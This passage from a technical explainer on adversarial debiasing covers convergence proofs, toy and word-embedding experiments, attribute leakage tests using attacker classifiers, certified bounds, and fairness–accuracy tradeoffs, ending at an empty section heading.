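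- L_adv is smooth, convex in U (shaped like a bowl) and concave in W (shaped like a dome);
- some weights W₀ make the predictor give everyone the same output;
- some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore ŷ, and are the best it can do against that constant output;
- training converges, to W* and U*.

The conclusion is that the adversary ends up gaining nothing from ŷ. The proof is a single chain:

L_adv(W*, U₀) ≥ L_adv(W*, U*) ≥ L_adv(W₀, U*) ≥ L_adv(W₀, U₀) = L_adv(W*, U₀)

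From left to right, the steps hold for the following reasons. The adversary would move towards U₀ if that lowered its loss, and the predictor would move towards W₀ if that raised the adversary's loss. U₀ gives the adversary its lowest loss when the predictor's output is constant. An adversary that ignores ŷ has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal.

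The other two propositions connect this to fairness, using the entropy identity from the previous section with ŷ in place of h. If the best adversary given ŷ cannot get its loss below H(a), the predictions satisfy demographic parity. If the best adversary given ŷ and y cannot get its loss below H(a|y), they satisfy equalized odds.

Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks violate the convexity assumptions, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. Convergence is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and q the gradient of the adversary's loss. With a fixed step size, the predictor stops moving only where g − proj_q g − λq = 0. The part of this along q is −λq, so q must be zero. The projection is then zero too, so g must also be zero. If the task loss is convex, g is zero only at its minimum,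 so the predictor can come to rest only where hiding the attribute doesn't raise the task loss. Plain reversal, which omits the projection, can settle at g = λq, a compromise in which some of the attribute still shows. The projection rules out such compromises, but when fairness requires a higher task loss, the weights at best keep moving around a fair solution.

Celis and Keswani point out that the 2018 paper does not guarantee convergence, and they bound the number of steps the projected rule needs. Their main result assumes that the adversary's loss is smooth and concave. It also excludes the same conflict by assuming that the lengths of g and q stay within a fixed ratio of each other, so that q can reach zero only where g does.

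The guarantee also depends on the adversary's strength. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear adversary can rule out only a linear relationship. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, while half of group 1 scores 0.2 and half 0.8. The averages are equal, so if the groups are the same size, an adversary that applies logistic regression to the score cannot predict a person's group better than chance. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would approve half of group 1 and no one in group 0.

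### A toy problem with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on made-up data for which the right answer is easy to work out. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v is normally distributed around r with variance 1. Two measurements of v, called u and w, each add independent noise with variance 1. The label y is 1 if w is above zero, and the predictor receives r and u.

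Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly

ŷ = σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

Those coefficients follow from the set-up. Given u and r, v has mean (u + r)/2 and variance 1/2, so w is normal with the same mean but variance 3/2. The probability that w exceeds zero is therefore Φ(0.41(u + r)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Since Φ(z) is close to σ(1.7z), this is about σ(0.7u + 0.7r).

With an adversary trained for demographic parity, the predictor became

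ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The weight on r is now negative. Because u is r plus noise, u − r is noise alone, with mean 0 and variance 2 in both groups. A model of the form σ(αu + βr + γ) has the same distribution of scores in both groups only if β = −α, so only the slope α and the constant γ remain to be fitted. When u = r, the probability that y = 1 is 50% in group 0 and 79% in group 1, or 64.6% on average. Since σ(0.6) is 0.646, γ should be about 0.6. The same calculation gives a slope of 0.61. The trained model is therefore almost exactly the best logistic model that satisfies parity.

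The ordinary model predicts 1 for people in group 0 when u is above 0, and for people in group 1 when u is above −1. The debiased model swaps these cut-offs.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True share with y = 1 | 50% | 76% |
| Ordinary model predicts 1 | 50% | 92% |
| Debiased model predicts 1 | 76% | 76% |

The debiased model reaches parity by using the protected attribute, with a stricter cut-off for group 1. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting r from the inputs would not have helped, since u is correlated with it. Without r, β would be zero, so parity would force α to be zero too, and everyone would get the same score. Zhang and colleagues say that the predictor usually has access to the protected attribute but does not strictly need it. In this example it does need it, so a lender who may not use the attribute as an input could not reach parity and still distinguish between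 applicants.

### Word analogies

The second experiment concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that differences between vectors capture relations between words. To complete "man is to woman as he is to ...", a program computes woman + he − man and looks for the nearest word, which should be "she". Embeddings also pick up stereotypes from their training text.

Zhang and colleagues defined a gender direction d, borrowing a method from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They took ten pairs of male and female words and found the main direction in which the members of each pair differ. Their predictor computes the usual analogy vector v and removes whatever lies along a learned vector w:

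ŷ = v − w(w·v)

The protected attribute is the component of the correct answer along d, and the adversary tries to predict it with a linear function of ŷ. The embeddings stay fixed, and w should ideally end up equal to d or −d.

Without the adversary, w had a length of 0.82 and was nearly perpendicular to d (w·d = 0.08). With the adversary, w had a length of 0.96 and w·d was 0.55. The top completions of "he is to she as doctor is to ..." changed from nurse, nanny, fiancée and maid to nurse, obstetrician, pediatrician and dentist. Zhang and colleagues think "nurse" stayed first because it is the nearest word to "doctor" in these embeddings. Analogies that are properly about gender, such as "man is to woman as he is to she", still worked.

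Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call w "highly correlated" with the gender direction d, which overstates the correlation. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.55, which puts them about 55 degrees apart. If v pointed exactly along d, the transformation would leave 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of its gender component in place.

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, object that the 2018 paper gives examples of improved analogies but no systematic evidence. They tested the projected rule on T5, a language model, while fine-tuning it to translate from English. The test sentences pair men and women with both stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs. The gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine sentences, scored out of 100, fell from 18.8 to 2.7 in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German, and translation quality barely changed.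 In German, however, the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical roles rose from 1.5 to 7.3.

Fleisig and Fellbaum adapted the 2018 update rule to work on a representation. Their adversary read the encoder's output, although they labeled it ŷ.

### The adversary's form, and the tuning it needed

For the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues designed a small adversary to enforce equalized odds:

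s = σ((1 + |c|) · σ⁻¹(ŷ))

â = σ(w₁s + w₂sy + w₃s(1 − y) + b)

Here σ⁻¹ turns a probability into log-odds, and c, b and the three weights are learned. Increasing |c| pushes scores toward 0 or 1. A score of 0.6 stays at 0.6 when c = 0 but becomes 0.98 when c = 9, so with a large c the adversary responds almost only to whether ŷ is above or below one half. Adding 1 to |c| keeps the adversary from wiping out the score by setting c to zero.

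The formula has a limitation that the paper does not mention. The true label y appears only when multiplied by s, so when s is close to zero, the adversary's output is almost the same whatever y is. In the Adult test data, women make up 15% of high earners and 39% of low earners, but the adversary cannot distinguish a high earner from a low earner if the predictor confidently rates both as low earners. The highest loss the predictor can cause is therefore H(a) rather than H(a|y), and the predictor can reach it only by giving women and men the same average s, which is close to demographic parity.

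Zhang and colleagues report that, before tuning, their models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They attribute this to local minima, but the blind spot may also have contributed. Giving the adversary y as a separate input would remove the blind spot, but AIF360 uses the original formula unchanged.

Raising λ during training helped. Zhang and colleagues set λ = √t, where t is the step number, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. By step 10,000, λ has grown to 100 and the step size has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its starting value. The adversary's influence therefore grows relative to the task's, but the updates still shrink toward zero because the product of λ and the step size falls as 1/√t. With this schedule, the error rates for men and women came within about one percentage point of each other. They still call the method "hard to get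 right and often touchy", and warn that poor settings make it diverge quickly.

People who run the method from a toolkit may not get this schedule. By default, AIF360 fixes λ at 0.1 and uses a hidden layer of 200 units, although its newer interface offers λ = √t as an option. AIF360's code also applies the projection to each set of weights separately and recomputes λ for each one. When Celis and Keswani ran AIF360's version on their altered census data, it predicted a low income for everyone in the three datasets where income depended most on sex. They scored it on parity, although the toolkit's adversary trains for equalized odds.

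Without tuning, adversarial debiasing can widen the gap it is meant to close. In Fairlearn's worked example on the Adult dataset, with demographic parity as the goal, the default settings produced a model that predicted a high income for 52% of men and 2% of women. That is a gap of about 50 points, compared with a real gap of about 20. With a growing λ and a shrinking step size, the gap narrowed to 13 points but reversed, with high incomes predicted for 26% of women and 13% of men.

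## Is the attribute really gone after training?

A protected attribute can remain in the representation h even after the adversary's accuracy, the usual measure of adversarial training, has fallen to the level of guessing. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a second classifier, an attacker, after the adversary had failed. The attacker could still predict the attribute from h.

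### The attacker test

Elazar and Goldberg had credit, insurance and hiring decisions in mind, but they knew of no public text dataset on those subjects that met their needs, so they used tweets. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it had mentioned another user. They took the positive and negative labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the writer's location and choice of words, so they actually separate African-American English from Standard American English. This makes race unusually easy to predict from the text. A classifier trained only to predict race labeled 83.9% of tweets correctly.

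Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that race did not help to predict sentiment and a blind guess at either was right half the time. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and updates a vector after each word. Its final state, a list of 300 numbers, was h. The task head and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1 connected the adversary to h. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

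For sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0%, no better than a coin toss. The attacker reached 56.0%. The other pairs of task and attribute followed the same pattern:

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
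| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Leakage is the attacker's margin over chance. Adversarial training cut it by more than half in the top row, from 14.5 points to 6.0, but by only about a sixth for gender, from 10.1 to 8.5. The adversary scored around 50% in all four cases, so its score could not be used to tell the larger reduction from the smaller one.

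These figures probably overstate how well the method hides race, because the attacker used the same tweets that the adversary had trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker identified race 59.7% of the time.

Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also built skewed training sets, in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones. They kept the attacker's data balanced, since otherwise it could have scored well just by detecting sentiment from h. The attacker identified race in 73.5% of cases after training without an adversary, and in 60.6% after training with one.

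An average attacker accuracy a few points above chance can also hide people whose group is easy to identify. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the balanced sentiment experiment with ten random starts, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Those tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word gets few updates during training, which may be why its link to one group survives. But most of the leakage came from the LSTM, not the word vectors. When Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of a well-protected encoder with the LSTM of an unprotected one, the attacker scored 67.8%. With unprotected word vectors and a protected LSTM, it scored 59.3%.

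### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The attacker and the adversary had the same design and the same data, so the most likely reason the attacker scored better is that h was fixed while it trained. Whenever the adversary learns to use a clue to the attribute, the next update to the encoder weakens that clue, and the adversary has to find another. Its accuracy at any moment can therefore greatly understate how much information about the attribute h contains. An attacker can train on a fixed h for as long as it needs.

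Another possible explanation was that adversarial training had removed the attribute completely from the encodings of the training tweets, but not from those of new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58% and 64%, so the encodings of the training tweets still contained the attribute.

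A classifier can also miss information because of its form. One way to remove an attribute is to repeatedly find and delete the directions in h along which a linear classifier can predict it. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) applied this method to tweets, and a linear attacker then identified the author's group 67% of the time. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied it to tweets from the same source, and a neural network attacker was right 87% of the time. The two studies differ in other details, but the 20-point gap suggests that much of the information had survived in a form that a linear attacker cannot use.

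The adversary also learns from a limited sample, and a later attacker may have a larger one, but this seems to matter less. In an image study, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues cut the training data to a quarter, and the attacker's accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 68.5%. Changing the size of the attacker network also made little difference, except that a single-layer attacker did slightly worse than deeper ones. Wang and colleagues still advise treating any measured leakage as a lower bound, since nobody can be sure of having trained the best possible attacker.

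In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) saw the failure described earlier, in which an adversary becomes confidently wrong. They penalized one version of their encoder whenever the adversary gave the correct group a high probability. With only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a fresh attacker could recover the correct one. For two-valued attributes, they therefore dropped this penalty and rewarded the encoder for making the adversary uncertain, so a confident answer counts against the encoder whether it is right or wrong.

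### Do stronger adversaries remove more?

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce the remaining leakage in three ways, none of which worked in every case. One was to enlarge the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For gender, the largest adversary cut leakage from 8.5 points to 5.4. For age, leakage was lowest with 500 units, at 4.3 points, but 5,000 units gave 10.2, more than with no adversary. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary did better than the original.

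Raising λ gave equally erratic results. At λ = 3, leakage of race rose to 10.2 points, and at λ = 5 the network could no longer learn sentiment and ended at 50% accuracy. It could still learn the mention tasks at λ = 5, and leakage of age fell to 3.2 points, the lowest figure for that attribute. But mention accuracy also fell, from 72.5% at λ = 1 to 69.0%.

Several adversaries with different random starts did somewhat better. Five of them lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the network could not learn the task. On the skewed sentiment data, five adversaries reduced leakage of race from 10.6 points to 8.6, but two adversaries raised it to 20.8. Elazar and Goldberg report a single number for each setting, with no measure of spread, so small differences may be noise.

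One weakness of such an ensemble is that its members tend to learn the same clue. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty for similarity between them. If Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the hidden-layer outputs of two adversaries for a batch of examples, the penalty is proportional to

‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖²

which is zero when the two sets of outputs are orthogonal, meaning that no hidden unit in one adversary overlaps with a unit in the other. Three adversaries trained this way gave fairer predictions than three ordinary ones, and the results varied less from run to run. They did almost nothing to clean h. A linear attacker identified the author's group 85.6% of the time with no adversary and 84.5% of the time with the three diverse ones.

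Han and colleagues think this was partly because most of their encoder was a pretrained model that they kept fixed. The adversaries' small step size, a tenth of the main model's, may also have contributed, because an encoder can evade a slow adversary without removing much information about the attribute.

The best results in text come from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who inserted a two-layer network, called a scrubber, between the encoder and the task head. Their encoder was BERT, a much larger language model than the LSTM. Scrubbing reduced the share of tweets in which an attacker could identify race from 81% to 58%. In the mention task, the attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 68.5% to within one point of chance, with no loss in task performance.

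This protection covered only the layer that the adversary took as input. An attacker predicting race had an F1 score of 58 using the scrubber's output, but 70 using the BERT output that fed into it. F1 combines two kinds of error, and random guessing scores 50 here. A company that shared the BERT output would reveal most of the information it had meant to hide.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker could learn the attribute, since it can reach the same final accuracy on two representations but need far more examples for one of them. They trained an attacker on 0.1% of the data, recorded its loss on the next block, retrained it on all the data so far, and repeated this until they had used all the data. The sum of these losses, called the description length, is small when a few examples are enough to reveal the attribute. For race, it rose from 176 without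 an adversary to 291 with the scrubber.

### Images, sentence pairs and gene activity

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could guess the gender of people in photographs from a network's predictions about them, such as which objects the photographs contained, rather than from h. The attacker was right 70.5% of the time for a network that recognised objects and 76.9% for one that recognised actions. Attaching an adversary to the last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing, reduced these figures to 64.9% and 62.7%.

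Some of that leakage is unavoidable if the network does its task accurately. Plates appear more often in photographs of women, so an accurate plate detector reveals something about gender. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the true object labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. An attacker given these labels identified gender correctly about 60% of the time. The adversary cut the leakage above that baseline from 9.9 percentage points to 4.6.

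Gender clues can also lie outside the person. When Wang and colleagues blacked out everyone in the photographs and ran the object network, the attacker still guessed gender correctly 64% of the time. Balancing the training data, so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, left the attacker's accuracy at 63%. They suggest that the network relies on things nobody has labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes and also appear more often with women, a network may link women with cooking even though the cooking labels are balanced.

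An attacker's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues found this in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), which studies a task unrelated to demographics. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In a popular dataset, a classifier can get the answer right about 69% of the time from the second sentence alone, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear when the second sentence contradicts the first. They trained an adversary to stop the encoder from passing on these clues, but a new classifier on the frozen encoder recovered nearly all of them. A classifier on an encoder with random, untrained weights still reached 63% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. The clues were already in the pretrained word vectors, which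 the adversarial training had left unchanged.

The same problem remains in recent work. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex, tissue and laboratory equipment. They updated the adversary five times in every training step to keep it strong. Its loss rose and then levelled off, as it should when the attribute disappears. But logistic regression, one of the simplest attackers, still recovered considerable information about the attributes from h. A larger λ usually reduced the amount recovered, though not steadily.

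Paul and colleagues blame the remaining attribute information on the adversary's limited capacity and on the correlation between some attributes and age, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging predictions of the other. The limited-capacity explanation is incomplete if a linear model can detect what a deeper adversary missed. It seems at least as likely that the adversary missed it because the encoder kept changing during training.

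### Does the leftover information matter?

Leakage from h and unfairness in the decisions can each occur without the other. For example, the task head can ignore an attribute that h contains.

When the data are balanced, fully hiding an attribute guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it guarantees both. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender approves the repayers in group 0 and the defaulters in group 1. The lender approves half of each group, so its decisions reveal nothing about group membership, yet every repayer in group 0 gets a loan and no repayer in group 1 does.

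The reverse also happens in practice. Shen and colleagues compared eight models on two tasks, predicting the sentiment of tweets and predicting a person's profession from a short biography. For each model, they trained a neural-network attacker on h and measured how much the share of correct predictions differed between groups, combining the differences for each true label into a single gap. Five of the models show the range:

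| Model | Tweets: attacker's accuracy | Tweets: gap in points | Biographies: attacker's accuracy | Biographies: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch (resamples the training data) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate (receives the attribute as an input) | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
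| Contrastive (mixes the groups in h) | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

The gated model leaks the attribute completely, yet it is among the fairest on both tasks. The contrastive model leaks least, but on biographies it has a larger gap in error rates between groups than the ordinary network. Across all the models, the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies, so leakage was almost useless as a guide to the size of the gap.

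That calculation gave the gated model a fifth of the weight, even though it is designed to leak the attribute. Across the average scores of the other seven models, lower leakage is still only weakly associated with smaller gaps for tweets (a correlation of about 0.25), and it is associated with larger gaps for biographies (about −0.5).

In Han and colleagues' experiments, training with three adversaries barely changed how well a linear attacker could predict the attribute from h, but it cut the gap between groups in true positive rates from 31.8 points to 8.4. The accuracy of an attacker that saw only the model's output fell from 70% to 61%. Training had mostly reduced how much the prediction depended on the attribute, while leaving the attribute itself in h.

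Some evidence does link leakage to unfairness. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) cites earlier work in which models whose representations revealed gender more easily also scored worse on measures of gender bias. Its method builds on that idea by giving less weight to training examples whose representations reveal the attribute. On tweets, this cut the gap in true positive rates from 26.7 points to 12.4. The two findings are compatible, because leakage may track unfairness among similar models that differ mainly in how much they rely on the attribute, yet be a poor guide to it when comparing adversarial training with a different kind of method. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) reports that fairness is similarly independent of another kind of bias, the links a model makes between groups and loaded words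 such as slurs or prestigious job titles.

Error rates and approval rates matter more than leakage for a lender that keeps h to itself, but leakage becomes more important when other people will attach their own heads to h.

An attacker is itself such a head, so if a careless or hostile customer used its guesses as decisions, the parity gap would equal its score on the measure Madras and colleagues use for adversaries. With groups of equal size, that score is twice the attacker's accuracy, minus 1. A leak that looks small as an accuracy can therefore allow substantial discrimination. At the 56.0% accuracy in the original experiment, someone could build a head on h with a parity gap of 12 points, and at the 59.7% on unseen tweets, the gap would be 19 points.

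Published encoders can leak far more information about a protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg attacked DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Its makers recommended it for detecting emotion and sarcasm. The attacker identified race correctly 84.7% of the time, slightly more often than a network Elazar and Goldberg had trained specifically to find race. A customer who based decisions on the attacker's predictions could create a parity gap of 69 points.

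### Bounds that hold for every attacker

Attacks can show that h leaks the protected attribute, but they can't rule out a leak, because a better attacker might succeed where others failed. A company that supplies representations to others would rather have an upper limit on the leakage. In principle, the best possible attacker's score provides one, but finding that attacker requires knowing how likely each value of h is in each group. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a neural encoder, because its output can take a practically endless number of values.

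*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by restricting h to a small number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of questions about x and gives everyone in a cell the same h. The best attacker then only needs to know which group is over-represented in each cell, which anyone can estimate by counting.

Suppose the tree divides the invented lender's 1,000 borrowers into two cells, North and South. In North, 450 of the 500 people belong to group 1, and in South, 450 of the 500 belong to group 0. The best attacker guesses group 1 for everyone in North and group 0 for everyone in South. These guesses are correct for 90% of each group, so no head can have a parity gap above 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 among these borrowers. To cover future borrowers from the same population, FARE replaces each observed share with the top of a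 confidence interval. For 450 out of 500, that is about 93%, which raises the limit to roughly 0.86. The full procedure also allows for uncertainty about the sizes of the groups and cells. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for any head, however complex, even one designed to discriminate.

The limit is useful only if the tree's questions leave each cell with a similar mix of groups. FARE therefore scores each possible question on how well it separates the labels and how evenly it leaves the groups mixed, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

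Jovanović and colleagues tested one such encoder on health records, with age as the protected attribute. A neural network trained on its output was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 points. The certificate's upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some classifiers trained purely for accuracy were less fair than the original network, so a supplier who had tested only that network would have underestimated the risk.

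These certificates require limiting h to a few values, which discards information, although the most accurate FARE models were within 1.5 percentage points of an unrestricted model. The certified limits can also be too loose to be reassuring, though more data tightens them. When Jovanović and colleagues reused encoders for new medical predictions, some had measured gaps below 20 points but certified limits above 70. These methods cannot certify an existing neural encoder, so adversarial debiasing as engineers normally practise it still has to be tested with attackers.

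Complete removal may be the wrong target anyway. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) points out that eliminating all leakage can make the representation useless. If the lender's encoder received only the postcode, for instance, an h that revealed nothing about group would have to ignore its entire input. The paper therefore sets a limit ε and looks for the most useful representation with I(h;a) ≤ ε.

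### How to test a trained model

A reasonable test of an adversarially debiased model would go as follows.

1. Freeze the model and decide what to attack. If only the decisions leave the building, attack ŷ. If anyone else will receive h, or the output of an earlier layer, attack exactly that vector.
2. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch, including a linear classifier, neural networks of different depths and a support vector machine. Give each one several random starts and report the most successful, choosing it on separate data so that luck does not inflate its score.
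3. Use people who played no part in training the encoder or the adversary, and keep some of them back for scoring the attacker. The number matters: with 10,000 people, chance alone moves an accuracy near 50% by about half a point, but with 100 people it moves it by five points, which would hide most of the leaks described above.
4. Balance the groups so that guessing scores 50%. If the aim is equalized odds, balance them separately among people with y = 1 and people with y = 0, and attack each set on its own. Otherwise the attacker can score well just because h predicts y.
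5. Run the same attackers on the ordinary model, on an encoder with random weights and on the raw input x. The ordinary model shows how much the adversary removed, and the other two show how easily the attribute can be read before any learning takes place.
6. Convert the best attacker's accuracy into the parity gap it makes possible, and report it next to the gaps in approvals and errors for the real task head. A small gap in the actual decisions may be enough for a lender that keeps h to itself.
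7. If the representation will go to users whom the supplier cannot supervise, use an encoder that comes with a certificate, and check that its limit is low enough to be worth having.

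## Why should hiding an attribute reduce accuracy?

Adversarial debiasing usually makes a model less accurate, which can happen for three reasons. If the groups have different base rates, no model can match every label and also satisfy demographic parity. The features that reveal the attribute may also predict the label, so the encoder loses information about both. Finally, training may fail to find the most accurate model that hides the attribute. Only the first reason limits every method that aims at parity, so it matters which one causes a given loss.

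### The floor that base rates set

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that holds for any model, adversarial or not. Let e₀ and e₁ be the error rates in the two groups, and p₀ and p₁ their base rates. If the model satisfies demographic parity, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof has three steps.

1. Take one group with base rate p, and suppose the model approves a share r of it. If r is above p, at least r − p of the group must be defaulters with loans. If r is below p, at least p − r must be repayers without them. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |p − r|.
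2. Demographic parity makes r the same in both groups, so e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁|.
3. The route from p₀ to p₁ by way of r cannot be shorter than the direct route, so the right-hand side is at least |p₀ − p₁|.

The invented lender has base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, so the floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is 0.30, and at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. If the lender could foresee every repayment and approved 45% of each group, it would refuse 15 repayers in every 100 people from group 0 and approve 15 defaulters in every 100 from group 1. Any shared approval rate between 30% and 60% gives the same total, so nobody can prove a higher floor from the base rates alone.

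Real adversaries hide the attribute imperfectly, and for them the floor is lower:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d

Here d is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall inside any one set of values of h. It is also the best possible adversary's score on the measure that Madras and colleagues use. If the best attacker could identify 56% of each group, d would be 0.12 and the lender's floor would drop from 0.30 to 0.18. A real attacker may miss something, in which case d is larger than its result implies and the floor is lower. Zhao and Gordon show that the inequality also holds if d is replaced by the model's parity gap, which anyone can measure.

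### The floor on the Adult data

In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, so the floor is 0.197. The ordinary network that Zhao and Gordon trained was wrong about roughly 19.5% of the men and 8.0% of the women, and these error rates add up to 0.275, which is already above the floor. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network that satisfies parity on these data and is at least as accurate as the ordinary one.

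The theorem rules out any predictor whose errors sum to less than 0.197, but it doesn't imply that an imperfect network will get worse. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the sum rose to 0.360 at the largest λ. The result is consistent with the theory, as they say, but a fall to 0.200 would have been too.

The floor also weights both groups equally, whatever their size. Women make up a third of the Adult data. If a model classified every man correctly but wrongly labelled enough women as high earners to match the men's rate, it would be wrong about 19.7% of women but only 6.4% of people overall.

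### What parity costs an imperfect predictor

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) is a better guide to the unavoidable loss. It derives the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach under demographic parity when labels are uncertain, assuming the classifier may know each person's group and decide some cases at random.

Let s be the true probability that a person repays. Approving that person is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and refusing is a mistake with probability s. Replacing the better decision with the worse one therefore adds |2s − 1| to the expected number of errors. Equalising approval rates adds the fewest errors if the changed decisions are about people whose s is close to 50%, because |2s − 1| is then close to zero.

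In the invented town, the data offer no such people, since everyone's chance of repaying is their group's base rate, 60% or 30%. The most accurate lender approves all of group 0 and none of group 1, and is right about 65% of people. Its error rates of 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 0.70, far above the theorem's floor of 0.30, yet parity still reduces its accuracy. Each refusal in group 0 adds 0.2 expected errors and each approval in group 1 adds 0.4, so the most accurate policy that satisfies parity is to refuse everyone. That policy is right 55% of the time, a loss of 10 points that the theorem does not predict. This also suggests that when an adversarially trained network collapses into giving everyone the same answer, the cause is not always a failure of optimisation. If the data reveal little beyond group membership, that may be the best fair model available.

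Xian and colleagues also show that parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal and the floor is zero. Suppose half of each group repays. In group 0, half the people have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance. In group 1, 80% of people have a 60% chance and 20% have a 10% chance. The most accurate lender approves 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. To match the approval rates, it would have to refuse another 30% of group 1, all with a 60% chance of repaying, which adds 6 percentage points to that group's error rate.

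### Features that carry both the label and the attribute

Training against an adversary that reads h affects the features themselves as well as the decisions. In a short biography, the word "midwife" reveals a person's profession and very probably her gender. If the encoder drops the word, it hides the gender, but the task head must then predict the profession from the rest of the text.

Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning*, using 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the pictures are in colour and the rest are grey. For the other five, 95% are grey. The adversary is trained to predict whether a picture is in colour, and it can be right 95% of the time by recognising the object alone. The reversed gradient then damages the features that identify the object.

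The adversary's mistakes support this account. After adversarial training, the adversary did worse than chance on pictures that went against the pattern, such as a grey picture of an object usually shown in colour. An adversary that guessed colour from the object would make these mistakes.

| Method | Accuracy on pictures that fit the pattern | Accuracy on pictures that go against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
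| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 87.0% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Gradient reversal with masking | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Separate classifiers for colour and grey | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.1% |

Kurmi and colleagues propose masking as a remedy. For each training picture, they find the features that raised the adversary's confidence in its answer. If the answer is right, those features probably reveal colour, so the method sets them to zero before the task head receives them. If the answer is wrong, those features probably reflect the object, so the method passes on only those. Masking recovered 5 points of average accuracy and left the network just as fair, so most of the accuracy lost to gradient reversal was avoidable.

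However, the size of the loss depends on the test. The average in the table gives equal weight to pictures that fit the pattern and pictures that break it. If the test pictures had the same 95-to-5 mix as the training pictures, the ordinary network would score 94.1%, gradient reversal 87.0% and masking 92.0%. Even the best debiased network would lose about 2 points, because it gives up a clue that is usually right. On the other image sets in the same study, where both kinds of picture also had equal weight, plain gradient reversal raised average accuracy. For recognising hair colour in portraits, with gender as the protected attribute, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.1%.

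### Losses from training itself

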